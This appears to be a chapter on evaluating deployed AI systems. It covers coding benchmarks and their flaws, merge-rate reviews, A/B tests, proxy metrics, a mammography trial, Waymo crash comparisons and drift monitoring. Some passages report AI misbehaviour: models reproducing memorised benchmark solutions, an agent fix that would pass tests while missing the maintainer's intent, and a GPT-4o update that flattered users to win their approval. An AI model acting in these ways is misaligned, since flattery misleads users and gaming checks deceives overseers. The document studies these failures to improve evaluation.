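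OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first being that many of the tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix fails if it uses another name. Even if the 362 unexamined problems were perfect, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model with no inside knowledge could then hardly score above 84 per cent, and the best published score had already reached 80.9.

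The second reason is that models did have inside knowledge. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each of the three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. While working on another problem, GPT-5.2 recalled release notes from a later version of the software, which mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description left out.

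Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that only 5 to 10 per cent of the problems were flawed, but its page on the benchmark now carries the label "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but later estimated that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

Private bug reports largely avoid the second problem if the code has never been public, but they still have the first, because the company's engineers wrote their tests to fit their own fixes.

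### Grading by the rule the system will use

The billing company's system works if an engineer reads the agent's change and merges it (accepts it into the product), which is also different from passing the tests.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, measured the difference by having four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, review 296 AI-written changes to three of the SWE-bench projects without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged years before, and would have merged only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. The adjusted merge rates were still on average 24 percentage points lower than the rates at which the models passed the automated tests.

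The gap was 35 points before the adjustment. The two figures imply that of every 100 attempts, about 57 passed the tests and the maintainers would have merged about 22, or 33 after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass. Some of their objections were about style, but others were that the change broke other code or did not fix the bug.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a change after review. The newest of the five models dates from 2025. Better instructions might prevent many of the objections, so the billing company should write down its coding conventions for the agent before the test. If its engineers will send changes back with comments, the test should include a round of comments too.

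Asking maintainers to review every change is slow, so Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tries to capture their judgement in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own code, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are "blockers", meaning that the maintainer would refuse a change that failed any one of them. Such a change scores zero, and any other change scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability. The grading software also runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on broken code cannot detect the bug.

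One task was to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would still see the full warning, so a test of the output might well pass. But if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the file would contain only the first line. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

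Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43 per cent more blockers. Some of the new criteria test thoroughness. For example, a report may describe a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug, and the agent has to fix both.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
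| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Kimi K3 was about 10 points behind Opus 5.5 on the older version of the benchmark and is 28 points behind on the new one. A company that chose the cheaper model because the older scores looked close could be disappointed once its tasks got bigger and its engineers became stricter.

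These scores can differ from merge rates. If six changes in ten clear every blocker and meet 80 per cent of the weighted criteria on average, the score is 48 per cent, although a maintainer might merge 60 per cent of the changes. Cognition reports each model at its best-scoring level of reasoning effort, which may cost more than an integrator wants to pay. The tasks are secret, which keeps them out of training data but makes it hard for outsiders to check the grading. Cognition also sells a product in this market. Epoch AI's page on version 1.1 has the label "Not enough info".

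### Checking the grader

An integrator that uses a language model to grade changes has to compare the model's verdicts with those of experts. Suppose two of the billing company's engineers review 100 of the agent's changes and agree that 60 deserve merging. The automated grader approves 54 of those 60 and 12 of the other 40. This gives a success rate of 66 per cent when the true rate is 60, which is close enough for many comparisons. But the engineers would reject 12 of the 66 changes it approved, or 18 per cent. The company could use this grader to compare two sets of instructions, but should not let it merge changes that nobody has read.

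FrontierCode's task writers looked for such errors by trying to get a bad solution past the criteria and then trying to write a good one that the criteria would reject. An integrator can do the same in an afternoon for its most important tasks. The integrator also needs to repeat the comparison with experts when the model changes, because a new model may make mistakes that the grader is worse at detecting.

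### Ten steps at 95 per cent

Suppose that fixing a bug takes the agent ten steps, such as reproducing the fault, finding its cause and editing the right file. It gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the fix. If the errors are independent, the agent succeeds with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

To fix 95 per cent of the bugs, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.5 per cent of the time. Checking the steps can also raise the share of bugs fixed. If a check catches four in five wrong steps and the agent retries those steps once, it gets 98.8 per cent of steps right and fixes about 89 per cent of the bugs.

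Assuming that errors at different steps are independent can make the estimate of how many bugs the agent will fix too low or too high. If the agent fails every step on the 5 per cent of reports that are in a language it handles badly, and never fails otherwise, its error rate is 5 per cent at each step, but it still fixes 95 per cent of the bugs. However, an agent that misunderstands a report at the start may do worse at every later step than it did when testers gave it correct starting points. The company should therefore run the agent on the whole task and count the bugs it fixes.

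The evaluation should also run each task several times. Suppose two agents both succeed in 90 per cent of attempts. One always fixes the same 90 bugs out of 100. The other has a 90 per cent chance of fixing any bug on each run, so it fixes only about 66 of the 100 in all four of its runs (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Engineers can learn which bugs not to give the first agent. They can't predict which of the second agent's fixes will fail, but if they have a reliable check, they can run it again when one does.

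*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they got credit for a group only if they answered all four variants correctly on all four runs.

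If each answer had a 97 per cent chance of being correct and errors were independent, only about 61 per cent of the groups would have had all 16 answers correct. The errors were therefore concentrated in certain groups. Even so, all five models could find the right answers in these groups when they had four tries.

Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the 86 per cent is not an estimate for everyday questions. Visual perception, which matters little to an agent that reads code, accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The exam also tests single answers rather than long tasks.

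Which figure matters depends on what happens after a wrong answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about the mugs can see that the answer is wrong and ask again, so the single-try score describes their experience fairly well. If the billing company has a model read customers' requests overnight and change their invoices, nobody is there to ask again. Customers also word the same request in different ways and send it every month. A customer who gets 11 correct invoices and one wrong one will complain about the wrong one, so the company needs to know how often all 12 are right.

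### When the supplier changes the model

An integrator can often ask for a fixed version of a model and should record the version with every test result. The supplier will eventually withdraw that version, and the integrator will have to repeat its tests on the next one.

Suppose the old version fixed 120 of the company's 200 test bugs and the new one fixed 126. The new version fixed 20 bugs that the old one didn't, but failed on 14 that the old one fixed. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 14 would happen about 40 per cent of the time, so the improvement may be luck. The 14 failures deserve more attention than the total. If ten of them concern tax calculations, the company may want to keep the old version for as long as it can.

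Some of the 34 results would have changed even without a new version, because the agent's output varies from run to run. Running the old version twice shows how many. If 30 results differ between two runs of the same version, most of the 14 failures are probably noise.

### Whether public scores are enough

Many companies will skip all this work. They will choose a model from public benchmarks and the supplier's own report, and switch if it disappoints them. Reasonable evidence supports this approach. METR does not object to using benchmarks to compare models, and its maintainers accepted more changes from newer models, which also did better on the tests. The rank correlation between scores on the two versions of FrontierCode is 0.83 among the eight models that Cognition scored on both. This is weaker support because one company designed both tests in much the same way.

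Epoch AI offers a better comparison between benchmark scores and performance on real work. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Epoch also gave models some of its own regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it expects of its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the same two models did best on this work, so someone choosing by the index alone would have picked them.

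That employer could not have learned from the index whether to hire either model. The two leaders averaged 65 per cent on Epoch's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested their successors and four other models, and none met the standard for an employee. The model with the highest overall score can also be the wrong choice for a particular job. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164, so the billing company would have done better to look at that part of the index.

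Public scores therefore work well for drawing up a shortlist, and sometimes a shortlist is all a company needs. A shop that uses a model to draft product descriptions, and has an employee read each one, loses little if the model is worse than its scores suggest. The billing company has more at stake. If its engineers need 15 minutes to review each change, grading 100 changes takes 25 hours, probably less time than they would spend correcting a month of wrong invoices.

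## Measuring whether the deployed model serves the goal

Before release, a team can only predict how a model will affect the outcome it cares about, such as hotel bookings, missed cancers or car crashes. Once the system is in use, the team can measure that outcome. To tell whether the new model improved it, the team would need to know what would have happened without the model, which nobody can observe. If a travel site installs a new recommendation model in May and bookings rise in June, the model may have helped, or people may just have been planning their summer holidays.

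### Dividing users at random

The most direct solution is to run the old and new models at the same time. Software randomly assigns each visitor to one of them and counts the bookings in each group. On average, the groups contain the same mix of families, business travellers and casual browsers, so a difference in bookings too large to be luck must come from the change of model. Online companies call this an A/B test, and doctors call it a randomised controlled trial.

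The comparison includes the effects of everything between the model and the goal. If the new model makes better suggestions but slows the page down, or if visitors ignore the suggestions, the number of bookings will reflect that. To calculate net benefit, someone has to decide how much harm a false alarm does, whereas a trial can measure that harm.

Groups can affect each other even when visitors are assigned at random. Suppose the new model is good at steering people towards hotels with one room left. Its group books those rooms, and the other group finds them gone. The test shows a gain even if the site sells no more rooms in total. The site could instead assign whole cities to one model or the other, but it would need a longer test because there are far fewer cities than visitors.

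### Better models and flat sales at Booking.com

The best-known evidence that offline scores can mislead comes from tests of this kind at the hotel site Booking.com. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) reports 23 cases in which the company compared a new model with the one already in use, both offline and in a randomised test on the site. The correlation between the offline gain and the gain in the business metric was −0.1, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.27. A better offline score was therefore almost no indication of whether more visitors would book.

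Bernardi and colleagues offer four explanations, three of which follow. First, a model that has been improved for years may already bring in nearly all the bookings it can, so there is little business value left to gain. Second, two good models agree about most users, so few people see anything different and the effect is hard to detect in a test. Third, a model can become accurate enough to unsettle people, who may not like a website guessing their plans.

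The fourth explanation is that the model may be optimizing a proxy. Data Science Central's *Surprise* quotes the paper's example of a model that learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a user was looking at. Users clicked, presumably to compare them, but seeing so many near-identical choices put them off booking. The 23 comparisons do not show how much each explanation contributed.

The result is about replacing one working model with another, so it does not mean that models are useless to the company. According to The Morning Paper's summary of the work, *150 successful machine learning models*, Booking.com's machine-learning projects tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects.

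Noise also makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) calculates by how much. Suppose the true offline and online gains from a series of changes have a squared correlation of 0.6. If 80 per cent of the variation in the measured offline gains and 50 per cent of the variation in the measured online gains is real, and the rest is sampling error, a team will observe a squared correlation of only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

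If Booking.com's measurements were that noisy, the top of its interval, 0.27, would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.43. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate relationship between offline and online gains, but not one strong enough to make online tests unnecessary.

### Testing only where the models disagree

Booking.com dealt with the second problem by testing only on users for whom the current and candidate models would produce different outputs. Half of these users got the current model's output and half got the candidate's. The company excluded everyone else because, when both models would show a user the same thing, that user's decision to book is no evidence of which model is better.

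The saving can be very large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d between two proportions near p, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

users. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent.

Suppose 4 per cent of users convert, meaning they book, and the models disagree about 5 per cent of users. Suppose also that the new model raises conversion among those users by a tenth, from 4 to 4.4 per cent. With d = 0.004, the formula gives 38,400 such users in each group. Since the models disagree about only one user in twenty, the site needs about 770,000 users per group.

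If the site compares all its visitors, the average improvement is only a twentieth as large, because 95 per cent of them see no change. With d = 0.0002, the formula gives about 15.4 million visitors per group, twenty times as many as the restricted test. As the models become more alike, even the restricted test needs more visitors. If the models disagreed about only 1 per cent of users, the restricted test would need 3.84 million visitors per group, and a test on all visitors would need about 384 million.

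The site must run both models for every visitor in the test to know where they disagree, and this takes time. The Morning Paper reports that in another experiment, Booking.com deliberately slowed its pages and found that about 30 per cent more delay reduced conversions by about 0.5 per cent. If both groups wait for both models, the comparison stays fair but does not measure the effect of the delay. The site can measure that effect by adding a third group that uses no model.

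The team also has to convert the test result into a gain for the whole site before deciding what the model is worth. If the users in the test account for 5 per cent of the site's total on the measured metric, a 10 per cent gain among them is a 0.5 per cent gain for the whole site.

Sites that show ranked lists can use another sensitive design, called interleaving. They mix the results of two ranking models into one list and count how often people choose results from each. *How well do offline metrics predict online performance of product ranking models* compared 114 pairs of product-search ranking models this way, counting the units people bought. Interleaving shows which of two models customers prefer, but because every customer sees results from both, it does not show how much either model would raise total sales.

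### When a proxy can replace the goal

Even a well-designed test may be too slow. A subscription business might have to wait a year to learn whether customers stay, so it judges most changes by something it can measure within days.

A proxy is a useful measure of a deployed model if changes that raise the proxy also tend to raise the goal. The two can be correlated across users even when this isn't true. On a travel site, for example, keen travellers click on many hotels and also book, so clicks and bookings go together. But if the site gets everyone to click more by showing them near-identical hotels, it hasn't made anyone keener to travel, and bookings may not rise. A team can learn whether raising the proxy tends to raise the goal only from past changes for which it measured both.

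Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, calls this condition "trial-level surrogacy", a term from medicine. Medical researchers had found that a laboratory measurement can correlate with longer survival even though drugs that improve the measurement do not reliably lengthen patients' lives.

Schultzberg derives a rule for deciding which changes need an online test, and illustrates it with a hypothetical customer service chatbot. The offline proxy is the share of test questions the bot resolves correctly. The goal is the share of customers who don't need to speak to a person or get in touch again within a week. The changes' true effects on the proxy and the goal have a squared correlation of 0.6, as before. The company accepts a 10 per cent risk of releasing a change that does not help.

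Under those assumptions, the company can release a change without an A/B test if the offline score rises by at least 2.94 percentage points, and drop it without one if the score falls by at least 3.02 points. Changes between those thresholds need a test. Under this rule, the company releases 14 per cent of changes and rejects 6 per cent without testing, so even this fairly strong proxy avoids only one test in five.

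Schultzberg applied the method to data from Upworthy, a website that had tested different headlines for its articles on its readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Across 183 tests, the estimated squared correlation between the effect on this rating and the effect on clicks was 0.023, after correcting for noise. A headline would have needed to gain 134 points on the 100-point scale to be released without a test, so none could skip testing. The low correlation is not surprising, because clarity and clicks are different goals, but it shows that a team can measure a proxy precisely and still learn almost nothing about the goal from it.

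A language model that grades the outputs can also be biased towards one version. In another of Schultzberg's examples, a change improves answers by 2 percentage points, but the grader recognises good answers from the new version 3 percentage points less often than those from the old one. The measured effect is −0.25 points, and adding more test questions would only make the team more certain of the wrong conclusion.

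A company that releases changes based on the proxy alone no longer measures how those changes affect the goal, so it also stops collecting the kind of data that justified relying on the proxy. Schultzberg recommends still running A/B tests on a random selection of these changes.

### Learning a proxy from experiments

The German online shop OTTO ran an experiment to find a good proxy. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, trained one recommendation model with an adjustable setting that favours either items people are likely to click or items they are likely to order. They gave each of five random groups of users a different setting for two weeks in 2024. Each group produced about 5.3 million impressions.

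The two offline metrics were Recall@20 and order density. Recall@20 is the share of clicked items that the model had placed among its top 20. Order density is the share of those items that the user went on to order.

| Offline metric | Online result | Change in result for a 1% rise in the metric | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Click-through rate | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
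| Recall@20 × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall@20 | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |

Settings with higher recall led to more clicks but fewer orders per click. The shop sold more overall, so its engineers have some reason to prefer recall when they have to trade one metric for the other.

The narrow intervals in the table make the evidence look stronger than it is. They come from 26.5 million impressions, but the experiment tested only five versions of one model, all along a single trade-off. By Schultzberg's standard, Wilm and Normann therefore have only five related observations. Any metric that rises steadily along that trade-off would have predicted the results about as well, so the experiment provides little evidence about a new model that improves recall in some other way, such as by showing more of what the user has just looked at.

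Sometimes a company can measure the goal during the test, but not precisely enough to rely on it. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, describes how Netflix handles this in one series of experiments, where the goal is "plays" and the proxy is "clicks". In 15 past tests of 50 variants, about 60 per cent of the variants had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only about 25 per cent had one on plays.

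Chou combines the two estimated effects into a single number,

Z = a × (effect on clicks) + (1 − a) × (effect on plays)

and launches a change if Z is significantly above zero. The weight a depends on the size of the test and on how closely effects on clicks have followed effects on plays in the past. In tests with fewer than about 2 million people per group, clicks get all the weight. At the typical size of 5 million they get 52 per cent, and at 25 million only about 10 per cent, because by then the test measures plays well enough.

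Suppose a change raises clicks by 0.6 and lowers plays by 0.4, in the same units. In a test with 5 million people per group, Z is 0.52 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.12. In a test with 25 million, it is 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.30. The larger test gives stronger evidence that plays really fell.

In Chou's simulations, the blended rule brought higher returns than either metric alone. When launch decisions depended only on clicks, the proxy metric, larger tests made it more likely that a change with no effect on plays would be launched by mistake, because they were better at detecting an effect on clicks.

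### Simulated users

Some companies would also like to replace the users in an experiment with a language model. They ask the model how a person would respond to each version of a product and treat its answers as the experiment's results. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) identifies two conditions for this to give the right answer, once the team has used human data to convert the model's predictions into human responses. First, the predictions must capture everything about the change that affects people. Second, the relationship between the predictions and people's behaviour must be the same for the new change as for earlier ones.

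The researchers tried the idea on 417 of Upworthy's tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Real readers' click rate was 0.116 percentage points lower for the questions. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, predicted each headline's click rate ten times, and the researchers averaged its predictions.

| Method | Estimated effect (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
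|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Model's predictions, unadjusted | −0.045 | 39% |
| Adjusted with a straight line | −0.056 | 48% |
| Adjusted with gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Adjusted with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

Persson and colleagues write that the last two methods, which can fit curved relationships, close the gap. The remaining differences are small enough to be chance, but the best estimate still misses about a third of the effect, so their claim is generous. A newer model might do better, but it would have to meet the same two conditions.

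Headlines are also an easy case. Spotify's article *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* explains that headline variants are all short texts of one kind, and that language models have been trained on a great deal of text about what makes people click. A new pricing scheme or page layout has no collection of similar experiments behind it, and nobody can check the two conditions for it without asking real users. Simulation is therefore least reliable for new ideas, where a company would most like to save time. Spotify still sees it as useful for discarding weak ideas before they reach a real test.

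### An update that users liked

A test on real users can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

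*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, states that the update's offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

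The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other signals. The update had also added those ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. If so, the training taught the model to earn approval, and the test then measured approval. Random assignment could not reveal the problem, because users did prefer the new answers at the time. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

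OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and committed to blocking a release over the model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates early. These steps are sensible, but a sycophancy test protects only against a problem the company now knows about. The expert testers noticed something nobody had thought to measure, so OpenAI's decision to take such impressions more seriously may prove more useful.

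### Cancers that appear between screenings

Medical trials usually define the outcome before they begin, and the best ones measure an outcome that matters to patients. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI can help with breast screening. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

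Earlier results had shown that screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, according to *AI support in breast cancer screening* from Lund University, which ran the trial. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good for patients, because some may grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening and the next one. These cancers tend to be aggressive, so fewer of them would suggest that screening had missed fewer dangerous tumours.

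Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report the final result for about 106,000 women. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the standard double reading group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

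The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. The trial succeeded, because the confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. That range includes no effect, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, an article on the medical news site ecancer, nevertheless reported a 12 per cent reduction as a finding. By the formula used for the hotel site, confirming a difference of this size would take about 600,000 women in each group, more than ten times as many as each group had in the trial.

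The trial did find a significant difference in sensitivity, the medical term for recall, measured here as the cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent with ordinary screening, with the same rate of false alarms. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, so most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found and little from the 11 fewer interval cancers.

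Because participants were assigned at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Some of the extra cancers found in the AI group are probably tumours that ordinary screening would have caught two years later, in which case that group should have fewer cancers at its next screening. Detecting any that would never have caused symptoms raises the sensitivity without helping anyone. Comparing deaths from breast cancer would show whether the extra detection saves lives, but deaths are even rarer and take many years to count.

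How good the result is depends on the health service's goal. The trial is strong evidence that this system saves reading time without missing more cancers, which is what a service short of radiologists wants. If the goal is to prevent deaths, the evidence is encouraging but not proof.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR has measured whether AI makes programmers faster. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

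METR (2025) thought it safer to conclude from this that people are bad at estimating how much time AI saves them, though many people took it as proof that AI slows programmers down. The developers used early-2025 tools and knew their code so well that they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would.

METR repeated the experiment with the tools of late 2025, and the estimates changed direction. METR (2026) reports that developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

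But METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up, and by more than these figures suggest, because some developers were no longer willing to work without it. They stayed out of the trial or withheld the tasks they most wanted AI for. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25 per cent. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, even a perfectly randomised trial will measure a saving of zero.

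Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the people and tasks that enter the trial. As a tool becomes popular, the people who agree to give it up for half their work become less typical, so the best time for a randomised trial is before most people depend on the tool. METR is redesigning its study and has also surveyed people about their speed and the value of their work. It regards surveys as a flawed complement to other evidence because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately. For example, its first group of developers wrongly believed that they had made a 20 per cent saving.

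### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Serious crashes are so rare that a randomised trial of driverless taxis would need many millions of journeys. Researchers instead compare the cars' crash rate with a benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed in the same places. This works only if the benchmark describes comparable driving.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, made such a comparison in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The miles are those Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel through January 2025. The crash data come from reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, and the human benchmarks come from police records and traffic data.

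The researchers adjusted the human crash rates to match the conditions in which Waymo drives. They counted only crashes of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas, because a rate that included motorways or quiet rural roads would describe a different task. They also had to allow for crashes missing from police records. The regulator estimates that about 32 per cent of crashes with injuries are missing, so they had to divide the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 per cent.

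At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles than the benchmark (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent), and 91 per cent fewer in which an airbag opened (76 to 98 per cent). Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the injury reduction would still be about 94 per cent. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. Waymo's cars were not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types, though for the rarest types there was too little data to detect a moderate difference either way.

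The adjustments can't make the comparison equivalent to a randomised one. Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive, and bad weather or an awkward pick-up point may affect taxis and private cars differently. The benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers and old cars with poor brakes. It is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace average driving, but the advantage over a sober driver in a new car would be smaller. Waymo employees also carried out the study and the company supplied the mileage, although outsiders can check the crash reports.

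Deaths were still too rare at this mileage to show whether driverless cars were safer. Suppose that human drivers on comparable roads are involved in a fatal crash once in 100 million miles. They would have a 57 per cent chance of having none in 56.7 million miles, so a driverless fleet with no fatal crashes over that distance might be no safer. The fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower, or about 474 million miles if it had one fatal crash.

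Waymo's fleet has driven much farther since January 2025, and Waymo can reach such totals sooner by combining miles from all its cities and software versions. But the combined total would reflect the average across them, so it would not show whether the newest software is safe in the first city where it has to drive in snow.

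## Monitoring whether the validation still holds

Waymo's crash figures describe its cars in particular cities over a particular period, and all validation evidence is limited in this way. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every medical prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and measurement methods change.

Nobody can know that date in advance, but a team can list the assumptions its evidence depends on and check them. The deployment stage of AMLAS includes such a list, and Paterson and colleagues say it should also cover how the team will notice if someone uses the model outside its safe scope. Each assumption needs a check and someone to act if the check fails. The entries below are for an imaginary hospital whose software warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis.

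| Assumption | Check | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients have a blood count within an hour of arrival | Daily share without one | Laboratory manager |
| Patients resemble those in the tests | Monthly comparison of ages, wards and test results | Data scientist |
| The same signs still point to sepsis | Doctors label a sample of records each quarter | Senior doctor |
| Nurses examine patients after a warning | Weekly share examined within 30 minutes | Ward manager |
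| The score only prompts an examination | Yearly interviews on the wards | Safety officer |

The sepsis model sold by the US health records company Epic gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count. For this reason, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, had to exclude between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis cases at each of four health systems. A hospital with a slow laboratory would get no useful warning for such patients, even if the model were accurate for everyone else.

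### Changes in inputs, answers and tasks

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. Sometimes only the inputs change. The hospital might open a cancer ward and admit many patients with weak immune systems, or buy a laboratory machine that reports results in different units. The old labels are still correct, so the team can fix the unit conversion or add examples of the new patients.

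In other cases, the right answer changes for the same inputs. A new virus might cause the fever and fast pulse that used to point to bacterial infection, or doctors might adopt a new definition of sepsis. Some of the old labels are then wrong, and training on more of them would make the model worse.

The task can also change while the data stay the same. Suppose the hospital starts using the sepsis score to decide who gets the last intensive care bed. The team tested the score as a prompt for a five-minute examination, where a false alarm does little harm. The model is as accurate as before, but the validation no longer applies. Statistics computed from patients' records would not show this change in use, so someone has to ask the staff how they use the score.

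A change in the prevalence of sepsis can look like a fault in the model. Suppose the model finds 60 per cent of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 6 per cent of other patients. If 4 per cent of patients have sepsis, 29 per cent of its alarms are real. If that share falls to 2 per cent, only 17 per cent are real, although recall and the false-alarm rate have not changed.

### Monitoring without the right answers

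The correct answer to a prediction may arrive months later or never, but the inputs are available immediately, and software can compare them with the test data. However, Epic's current sepsis model uses 66 inputs, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). If a hospital tested each input daily at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it would get about three false alarms a day even if nothing had changed. At a large hospital, the tests would also detect real changes too small to matter. It is better to find out beforehand how far each input can move before the model's results suffer, and to set the alarm limits there.

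The distribution of outputs is simpler to watch. If the model normally flags 80 of 1,000 patients a week, chance alone will seldom take the count below 63 or above 97. A week with 120 flags needs an explanation, such as a flu outbreak or a faulty thermometer.

Neither check can detect a change in the correct answers if the inputs stay the same. The model's outputs will also stay the same, so both charts will stay flat while the model becomes less accurate.

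Doctors may notice such a change because they see the patients, so the team can count how often they override the model. But a fall in overrides from 20 to 5 per cent could mean either that the model has improved or that the doctors have stopped checking its output. Recording the doctors' reasons for overriding the model helps the team interpret the rate. For software that grades prostate biopsies, *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* recommends also recording the model version and the scanner and staining conditions. With these records, the team could trace a run of disagreements to a new scanner.

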